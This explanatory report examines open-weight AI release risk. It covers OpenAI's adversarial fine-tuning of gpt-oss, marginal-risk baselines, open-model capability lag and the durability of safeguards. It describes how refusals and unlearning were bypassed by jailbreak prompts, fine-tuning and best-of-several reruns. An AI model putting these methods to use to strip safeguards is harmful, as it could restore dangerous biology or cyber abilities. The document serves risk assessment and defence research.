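### Which way the comparison leans

OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss that it had trained to be dangerous with rival models that it had not trained. The rivals in the table also had no web browser, while the fully trained gpt-oss did. When the rivals refused the long questions about biological threats, OpenAI used prompts designed to get past the refusals, according to a later web version of its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A model prompted this way can give worse answers than one that no longer refuses.

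All of this makes the rivals look less dangerous than they would be in an attacker's hands, and gpt-oss more dangerous by comparison. Suppose gpt-oss scores 76 after malicious training and a rival scores 75 without it. If the same training would raise the rival to 80, gpt-oss is really four points behind, not one point ahead, and an attacker would do better to start from the rival. OpenAI found that gpt-oss had only a small advantage even though the comparison favoured it, which strengthens OpenAI's second conclusion.

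The uneven comparison doesn't affect the first conclusion, because whether gpt-oss can reach High doesn't depend on how well DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models do. If those models would have scored much higher after malicious training, the release of gpt-oss is less important, but only because people may already have had access to something more dangerous than OpenAI measured.

Test scores also leave out some of what makes a model useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, and how often it makes things up. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If a rival with the same score needs several such processors, some people who could misuse gpt-oss-120b could not run the rival.

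### METR's review

OpenAI sought outside reviews of its method from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR saw an early draft of the paper, transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini and a description of the training data. OpenAI limited the reviewers to suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR has published an account of its review, which OpenAI had the right to approve under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI required METR to cut a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, but this did not change METR's conclusions.

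METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline in earlier testing, so the outcome for gpt-oss might depend heavily on it. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, so the malicious training better matched the skill that mattered most.

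The published counts of how many recommendations OpenAI adopted don't agree. METR writes that the model card indicates OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17, but METR's own table lists eight: five of seven on drawing out the model's abilities, two of six on additional tests, none of one on safeguards, and one of three requests for information. The model card gives a total only for all the reviewers together, 11 of 22, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR's "nine" may come from that last figure. METR agrees that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations.

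METR's more serious complaint is that OpenAI never published the criteria for calling a model High. METR asked for them during the review and raised the matter again after the paper appeared. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share or explain them, or describe how it had registered them. It said it decides by weighing test results, likely attacks, safeguards and other evidence together.

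That kind of judgement is defensible because no single test measures the danger of a biological attack, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the release's most important claim. o3 was below High if the threshold required a model to beat the experts on all four earlier tests, but above it if three were enough. In the second case, a score slightly lower than o3's would offer no reassurance about gpt-oss. As a practical compromise, METR suggests that OpenAI regularly update its thresholds and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before the tests begin.

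### The start-up that the test left out

METR explains in a footnote that the review did not consider anyone with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker. Its example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss, deliberately or accidentally making it more dangerous, and then releases the new weights.

A start-up that trains the model to be better at biology seems one of the likelier sources of a dangerous derivative. The licence allows it to change the model and publish the result, so it has no reason to hide. It may employ better biologists than the people who assembled OpenAI's test data, and may own laboratory results that nobody else has. It also has a commercial motive to make the model as good at biology as possible. Wallace and colleagues point out that dangerous ability can be a by-product of training for general science.

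The start-up would probably train the model differently, too. It might train it on a large body of biological literature, including some of the material OpenAI had filtered out, before using reinforcement learning. The study didn't test that combination.

Once the start-up publishes its weights, anyone can use them, including people who could not have paid for the training. The start-up might test its model first and decide not to publish, but OpenAI cannot make it do either.

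OpenAI could fairly reply that it can't anticipate everything a well-funded company might do. It had earlier told the US government that tests should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", and this start-up isn't malicious. It could also say that such a company might just as easily start from another open-weight model. That is a good argument about marginal risk, but the ceiling set by OpenAI's test still doesn't cover what such a company could do.

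The study therefore supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's first conclusion suggests. It gives good evidence that an attacker with a seven-figure budget, using methods like OpenAI's, would not have brought gpt-oss to High in 2025. The model card states more broadly that the model fell short "even with robust fine-tuning", and a reader could easily assume that this includes the start-up.

### Later open models

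OpenAI did not repeat the test for its next open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025. These are two fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) argues that the earlier worst-case results still apply because the new training used no additional biology or cybersecurity data.

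That is reasonable for a small change whose details OpenAI knew, but it would be less reasonable for a larger one. Someone who attacks the new models starts with OpenAI's additional training already done, so the old result carries over only if that training does not help the attacker. OpenAI did repeat its ordinary safety tests, and one of them showed a side effect. The smaller model's share of safe answers to difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing fell from 74% to 66%.

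Other developers and researchers have adopted parts of the method. Meta's 2026 framework requires similar training before the company publishes weights, and the developer of Inkling, a later open-weight model, ran its own fine-tuning study. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to specialised biology models and assumes that attackers will fine-tune them on public data. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary for any open-weight release.

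Nobody seems to have rerun the 2025 tests on the original comparison models alongside current ones, so there is no exact current ranking, but the original models are all well behind the leading ones. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cybersecurity tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks in that evaluation.

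Closed models have advanced even further. In 2025 neither o3 nor gpt-oss could complete a simulated network attack unaided. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

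These advances make the release of gpt-oss look less important in hindsight, since an attacker can now download a better model. They also make OpenAI's argument harder for other developers to reuse. The argument worked in 2025 because the fully trained gpt-oss still scored slightly below o3, which OpenAI considered safe enough. The developer of an open-weight model that nearly matches GPT-5.5 can't expect it to score below o3. They would have to measure it directly against a threshold, and OpenAI has not published one.

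## Arguing that release adds little risk beyond what already exists

When OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, it was making a claim about marginal risk. Marginal risk is the expected harm if a developer releases a model, minus the expected harm if it doesn't:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

Suppose an attack causing $10 billion of damage has a 2% chance of happening each year, and releasing a model would raise that chance to 2.1%. Expected harm would rise from $200 million a year to $210 million, so the marginal risk of the release is $10 million a year. The developer can truthfully say that its model adds only 5% to the expected harm, even if it thinks the total is far too high.

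Expressing the added risk as a fraction of existing risk can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

Harm without the release is harder to estimate than harm with it, because nobody will observe it if the release goes ahead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates that harm first. It uses historical rates, incident reports and experts' comments to estimate each stage of an attack as if language models did not exist, and then estimates how much language models add. This should work better for fraud, which has a long record, than for a kind of attack that has never happened.

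### Six steps for judging a release

The idea entered the debate over open models through a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that the brief asked people to judge open models relative to closed models or older technology. In February 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into six steps:

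1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, including with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

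Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of threats from phishing to biological weapons. They judged six incomplete and insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. In a summary for Stanford HAI, they call the MIT exercise with the 1918 influenza virus a cautionary tale about leaving out a baseline. Two studies from early 2024 did compare language models with the internet, and found that the models gave no significant extra access to the information needed for a biological attack.

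The same steps can also show that a risk is large. Kapoor and colleagues applied them to two examples. In one, software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low because attackers already had free tools for this and they knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

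They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but people could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and share it with others who had no technical skill. Many of these models could run on a phone or laptop, and the harm was already well documented.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It has no method for weighing added risk against added benefit, and it covers only threats that somebody has thought of.

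### The US government's use of the idea

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, used marginal risk as the basis for its report on open model weights. Most organisations that sent comments, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, supported this approach.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from existing open models. Failing any one comparison was enough to exclude a risk, so the comparison most favourable to release could decide the result. NTIA noted that the third comparison mattered mainly for policies that would restrict the publication of weights.

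NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter stated that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information freely available on the internet. It found the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear, and said the most significant near-term increase might be in phishing and other ways of deceiving people.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the added risks came to substantially outweigh the added benefits.

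NTIA recognised a weakness in this plan. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify withholding a model may appear only after its release. NTIA therefore wanted the government to use closed models as an early warning, and to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it.

### The best case for release

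Defenders of openness can build a strong argument on marginal risk. Let M be the model a developer wants to publish and X a model that is already public. The argument has four premises:

- People can modify X to be at least as dangerous as any modified version of M.
- Nobody can recall X.
- Anyone who would misuse M could use X just as cheaply and easily.
- M offers benefits that X doesn't.

If all four are true, withholding M protects nobody. An attacker will use X instead, while a hospital or security team that would have benefited from M has to do without it. The developer therefore has to show only that attackers could do as much with X as with M. It doesn't have to show that M's refusals would survive fine-tuning, or find an upper limit on what attackers could do with M.

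The release might reduce harm, because security teams can use the model too. Kapoor and colleagues argue that automated analysis tends to favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Relying on a few closed models also has risks, because a flaw in one could affect everything built on it, as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws affected computers with the same kinds of processor.

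The marginal risk argument also concerns fairness. If a government restricts an open model but not an equally risky closed model or search tool, it loses the benefits of openness and gains little safety. NTIA gave this as a reason for using marginal risk.

The marginal-risk argument works well for a model that is no more dangerous than earlier open models, which is true of most releases. It doesn't work for a model that surpasses every other open model in a dangerous skill, because no existing open model is equally capable. The developer of such a model has to base the argument on closed models, web search or what a rival is about to publish.

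### Which baseline counts

The choice of comparison can determine the result. Suppose a hypothetical scale measures how much a person could achieve with each tool, and 100 marks the point of serious danger. The new model scores 63 after an attacker has modified it.

| What the attacker could use instead | Score | What the new model appears to add |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10 | 53 |
| A closed model whose safeguards work | 15 | 48 |
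| The best open model, as released | 45 | 18 |
| The best open model, after modification | 60 | 3 |
| A closed model whose safeguards the attacker can evade | 80 | Nothing |

These comparisons can all be accurate. The first estimates how much AI has added to the danger, and the comparisons with closed models show how much depends on those models' safeguards. For a decision about one release, the right baseline is usually a modified version of an existing open model, because an attacker can already get one. Comparing a modified model with an unmodified one overstates what the new model adds, as happened when OpenAI tested a fine-tuned gpt-oss against rival models it had not fine-tuned.

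The comparison must also assume the same attacker budget for both models. If modifying the older model to score 60 would cost $1 million and nobody has published the modified version, an attacker with $50 doesn't have a model that scores 60.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently specify whether they compare a model with the world before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or with the riskiest models now available. It recommends that they state which baseline they use. This would take almost no effort and would let readers know what a reported increase in risk is measured against.

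### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the new estimate on two kinds of test.

One test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

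The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cybersecurity. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The simulations also had no active defenders, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

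The estimate covers only cybersecurity. For general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

A steady lag doesn't mean steady risk. If F(t) is the ability of the best closed model at time t, and open models trail by L months, the best open model has ability

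O(t) = F(t − L)

If the lag L between open and closed models stays constant, open models improve as fast as closed ones did L months earlier. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had seen. In July AISI cautioned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would make similar advances. By December it had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open model matched a closed model from June on three new simulations with stronger defences. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same while openly available models had become more capable.

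### What the lag does to each comparison

The lag hardly affects a comparison with web search, because a search engine can't carry out any part of a network attack. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. According to TechInformed, they judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The developer of a leading open model can no longer argue that, for cyberattacks, the model adds little to what people could find online.

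By the time an open model acquires an ability, closed models have usually had it for several months. The release mainly adds access without the host's safeguards. How much harm this causes depends on how well those safeguards were working and on what defenders did during the lag. Security teams can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have an open model that can find them too. The lag has fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7, which leaves defenders two or three months less to prepare.

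An open model's lag behind closed models doesn't show how much it adds to existing open ones, and it can add a lot even when the lag is large. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest closed models. It reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. But GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, had reached only step 11. A developer could accurately describe Kimi K3 as far behind the frontier or as a considerable advance for open models.

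Modified open models may be closer to the frontier than these figures suggest. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker who trained one specifically for cyberattacks might reduce the lag further, but these tests don't show by how much.

### Whether a rival would release anyway

A developer whose model is more capable than every existing open model can argue that someone else will soon release an equal one. The short lag makes this plausible, but the developer's release would still make those capabilities available sooner.

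Suppose the model would cause harm at a constant rate for 24 months, after which better models would make it irrelevant. There is a probability q that a rival publishes an equally dangerous model after d months, and the second model adds no harm of its own. The release then adds

q × d + (1 − q) × 24

months of harm. If q is 70% and d is 5, that comes to 3.5 + 7.2 = 10.7 months. The likely rival cuts the added harm by more than half, but even a certain one would leave five months. Those months matter most when defenders are urgently repairing the flaws that the model can find.

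The argument can also be self-fulfilling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected releases as part of the existing risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If two developers have equally dangerous models and each publishes because it expects the other to, each can say that its own decision changed little, even though there would have been no harm if neither had published.

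*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the case of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every operator liable.

The short lag is also weak evidence about what would happen if a leading developer withheld its weights, because the lag depends on what leading developers choose to publish. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, the gap AISI measured in December might have been wider. To show that a rival would release anyway, a developer needs evidence about a particular rival, such as an announced date for publishing the weights.

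### Equal scores, unequal harm

Two models with the same score can cause different amounts of harm. Williams and colleagues argue that a second risky model adds nothing to misuse only if attackers already know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using the two together. They consider the last condition unlikely to hold, because one model may be good at a part of the task where the other is weak. They wrote about companies that lower the safeguards on their own models, but the reasoning applies equally to publishing weights.

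A new model could also add a lot of risk by making an existing ability much cheaper. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Costs also vary between open models. AISI estimated that a long run of its network simulation cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. Actual costs depend on who runs the model.

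Ease of use similarly increased the harm from fake sexual images. Skilled people could already make them, but open models let people without that skill make them too.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate an open model's danger. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspects that some open models do better on standard tests than on unfamiliar work, and thinks Moonshot may have tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks. Clark's company sells closed models, but other evidence is consistent with his suspicion. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that Kimi K3 trails the best closed models more in working reliably through a long operation and recovering from setbacks than in basic knowledge. An attacker could therefore accomplish less with an open model than with a closed one that scores the same on short questions.

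For accidents, the number of users matters more than whether a similar model already exists. When a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will harm more people if it attracts new users. The argument that an attacker could use an existing model instead doesn't apply to these users, because they weren't looking for a dangerous model.

### How small increases add up

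Even if every developer measures marginal risk perfectly, a rule that allows small increases can lead to a dangerous model. Return to the scale on which the best open model scores 60 and danger begins at 100. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best existing one. If each release uses the full allowance, the best score after n releases is

60 + 3n

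The 13th release scores 99 and the 14th scores 102, which crosses the line even though no developer made a significant change under this rule. Five developers each publishing four such models a year would reach the 14th release in less than nine months. Cutting the allowance to one point would only delay the crossing until the 40th release.

After that, the rule gives even less protection, because any later model that scores 102 adds nothing to the best existing score and so passes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and objects to comparing a new model with every other available one, because some widely copied models already lack adequate safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk can rise undetected when the baseline keeps moving.

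Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some scores in the gpt-oss study had margins of error of several points, so a real increase of three points could look like no increase.

One good reply from supporters of openness is that the argument about M and X requires the new model to be no more dangerous than the old one. If every developer followed that rule, the best score would stay at 60 however many models they published. The accumulation problem affects only the looser claim that a release adds "little" or does not "significantly" advance what is available, but OpenAI made that looser claim for gpt-oss. Few developers are likely to adopt the strict rule, because it would stop open models from improving in any skill that attackers could use, including skills that defenders want.

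The other reply is that society's defences improve too. With better software security, a model that would be dangerous today might be tolerable in two years, which would move the danger line from 100 to 120. But the line will rise only if people do that work. At three points per release and 20 releases a year, open models gain 60 points a year, and defences would have to improve at the same pace to keep the gap from shrinking.

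### Who accepts an absolute limit

The usual remedy is to keep the marginal comparison and add an absolute threshold that no release may cross, whatever else is available. In the example, a threshold of 100 would stop the 14th release even though it added only three points. Developers could get the same result by always measuring from the original baseline of 60 and allowing a total increase of less than 40.

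Tse and colleagues propose a framework for open models that compares each release with existing tools, but would suspend any release that crosses a "red line" for unacceptable outcomes. They also recognise that small increases in risk can compound, and ask developers to review their thresholds periodically.

The framework's testing recommendations still depend on a moving baseline, the capability of the best closed models. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass this baseline and lighter checks for those well below it. If open models stay several months behind, most will qualify for less than the most intensive testing, even as each generation becomes more capable. The red lines prevent this from becoming a loophole only if developers test thoroughly enough to notice when a model crosses one.

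OpenAI also applied both tests to gpt-oss. But as of October 2025, its Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its required safeguards if a competitor released a High model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts, judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

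Williams and colleagues found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time said that if it lowered its safeguards because of competitors' models, it would acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but worry that using competitors as the baseline lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone. They note that an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

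The comparison with airlines fits accidents better than misuse. A second unsafe airline kills more people, but an attacker who already has one dangerous model may gain little from another. Once a model above the threshold is public, withholding an equally dangerous one may therefore do little to stop attackers. An absolute limit is most useful before anyone has crossed it, and the first developer to cross it can't argue that an equally dangerous open model already exists.

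Some supporters of openness set no such limit. The software company Databricks told NTIA in 2024 that developers should be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level" because the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks. NTIA took a middle position. It wrote that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another, and it wanted thresholds for specific dangers. But it would restrict weights only when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

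A limit on total risk also needs someone to track the total, which no single developer has much reason to do. NTIA wanted the US government to do this, but acknowledged in 2024 that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

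## Safeguards meant to survive modification

A developer whose model would cross an absolute limit can keep the weights private or change the model before release in a way that others can't easily undo. The case for releasing a model changed this way depends on tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard inside the weights survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

Let K(M) be the lowest cost of any modification that brings the model M to the capability threshold T:

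K(M) = min { cost(t) : C(t(M)) ≥ T }

A ceiling claim with budget B is true when K(M) is greater than B, and a safeguard is durable if it raises K(M). As with any ceiling claim, one successful attack with a budget below a high estimate of K(M) disproves the estimate, but failed attacks can't prove it.

The argument also assumes that attackers cannot get around the safeguard without changing the weights, and that the model stays useful, since otherwise the developer might as well publish a weaker one.

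*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares claims that a safeguard is durable to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it can't be opened.

### How the safeguards work

Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data. The developer chooses a subject the model shouldn't learn, uses software to find and remove documents about it, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. The developer has to choose the subject and the filtering method before training starts, and may discover a mistake only after paying for the whole run.

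Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects text about the dangerous subject and text about subjects on which the model should stay capable. In one common method, further training scrambles the model's internal activity on the dangerous text while keeping it steady on the harmless text. This takes much less compute than training a new model.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make an attacker's fine-tuning fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR. The developer first makes the model unlearn the dangerous subject, then repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning a copy of it. After each simulated attack, the developer adjusts the original weights so that the model would learn less from the same attack.

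### Durability claims that failed on retesting

TAR's developers reported that it withstood most of 28 attacks, some of them thousands of training steps long (a step is one update of the weights). Qi and colleagues reran three of these attacks on the published version of Llama-3-8B, five times each, changing only the random element in the training. TAR's developers had reported scores on a four-option biology test of about 25% after two of the attacks, no better than chance, and about 45% after the third. In the reruns, the best of the five attempts at each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. An attacker can keep the best of several attempts, so an average or a single run is weak evidence of durability.

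Qi and colleagues found a similar weakness in RepNoise, which turns a model's internal response to harmful requests into noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In two of the three settings that Qi and colleagues retested, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as an undefended one.

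The way testers ask questions can also hide a model's knowledge. The first published TAR model scored 25% on the biology test in the standard format, but over 45% when testers used Llama 3's ordinary chat format and read the model's full answers. A second version fixed this, but few people would want to use it. It often gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and scored 5% on school mathematics, compared with 74% for the original Llama model. It also answered more harmful requests on other subjects than the original did.

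Unlearning without this extra protection is even weaker. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that a widely used unlearning method had suppressed. The researchers who ran it concluded that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as refusal training does.

Newer tests are designed to avoid some of these mistakes. *TamperTest* measures safety and general ability throughout an attacker's fine-tuning, because a model that looks safe at the end may have stopped working. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even good fine-tuning tests are incomplete, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources.

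### Training a model that never learned the subject

The best-known evidence for a more durable safeguard comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training data for some of the models left out most of the biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

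The researchers built the filter by having a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. The stricter version removed any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training data. A gentler version used a second program to restore harmless documents to the data for the final phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

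O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. They first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer would score 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version that doesn't show the model all the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, but about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

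The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading unlearning method. So filtering can also protect against accidental loss of the safeguard, a common problem with refusals.

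O'Brien and colleagues used small models without chat training and tested them only on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. They also acknowledge that a better attack might recover the knowledge faster.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of what each model was originally trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack needs about $50 of computing, and that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

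The text could cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the benchmark and its datasets cost over $200,000, and they suspect that genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur who has a graphics processor but no specialist data. It would do less to stop a biology company that already has the data, such as the start-up that OpenAI left out of its test of gpt-oss.

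Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested a case in which the missing data is easy to get because most of it is public. They trained specialised biology models, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, to predict the building blocks of proteins, and left viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering made the larger models substantially worse at tasks involving viruses and had little effect on their performance with other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored performance for under $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

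The cost rose with the size of the model, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Even at a hundred times the cost they measured, though, an attacker would pay less than $8,000.

Withholding the dangerous data may not be enough either. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, it recovered 63% of its lost ability to predict how mutations affect viral proteins. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained, but what the filtered model can do matters more to an attacker than that gap.

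A more basic objection concerns what slow relearning proves. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) expresses complete filtering as

I(D; Θ) = 0

where D is a sample of harmful data, Θ is the trained weights, and I is the information that one carries about the other. Zero means that the weights contain no information about that particular sample. They may still contain general skills, learned from safe data, that help the model learn the harmful task quickly.

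The paper also rearranged the weights of an unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing any of its answers. The model then relearned more slowly than a filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge. Part of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured may therefore come from how the weights are arranged, which a determined attacker might be able to change.

### Results from larger and stricter filtering

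Removing whole documents from training data can discard useful text and miss dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

The largest model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold reduction in compute. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, while its scores in subjects outside biology and medicine hardly changed. It also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model, which counters a common worry that a model must understand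 a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

The results on relearning were less impressive. Restoring the largest model's medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token filtering as after unlearning, but document filtering required only 1.5 times as much as unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues had found more than a tenfold advantage for document filtering, perhaps partly because their filter deliberately removed a lot of harmless text too. Casper and colleagues similarly suspect that a filter's details matter a great deal, since OpenAI's reduction of biology data for gpt-oss did not easily improve safety.

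Developers can combine filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Restoring medical knowledge to a model with one billion weights then took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 attack on *Deep Ignorance*, the computing would cost about $1,000. Finding the extra text might be a bigger obstacle if the attacker couldn't reuse the same documents.

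None of these experiments used a model with more than 7 billion weights, while DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion. The trends at smaller sizes don't show what would happen at that scale. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover, but Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models on one of their main tests.

### Removing a subject while keeping the rest

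Filtering gives everyone the same restricted model, including a vaccine researcher who needs the missing knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to put such knowledge in separate, removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. During training, virology text always changed the virology module but only sometimes changed the shared weights. A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep the full model for trusted users.

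Across models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting modules worked about as well as filtering. One training run could also replace five runs on separately filtered data. The method did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the training data, because much of the knowledge in unlabelled virology text still ended up in the virology module. This could be useful because no filter finds everything.

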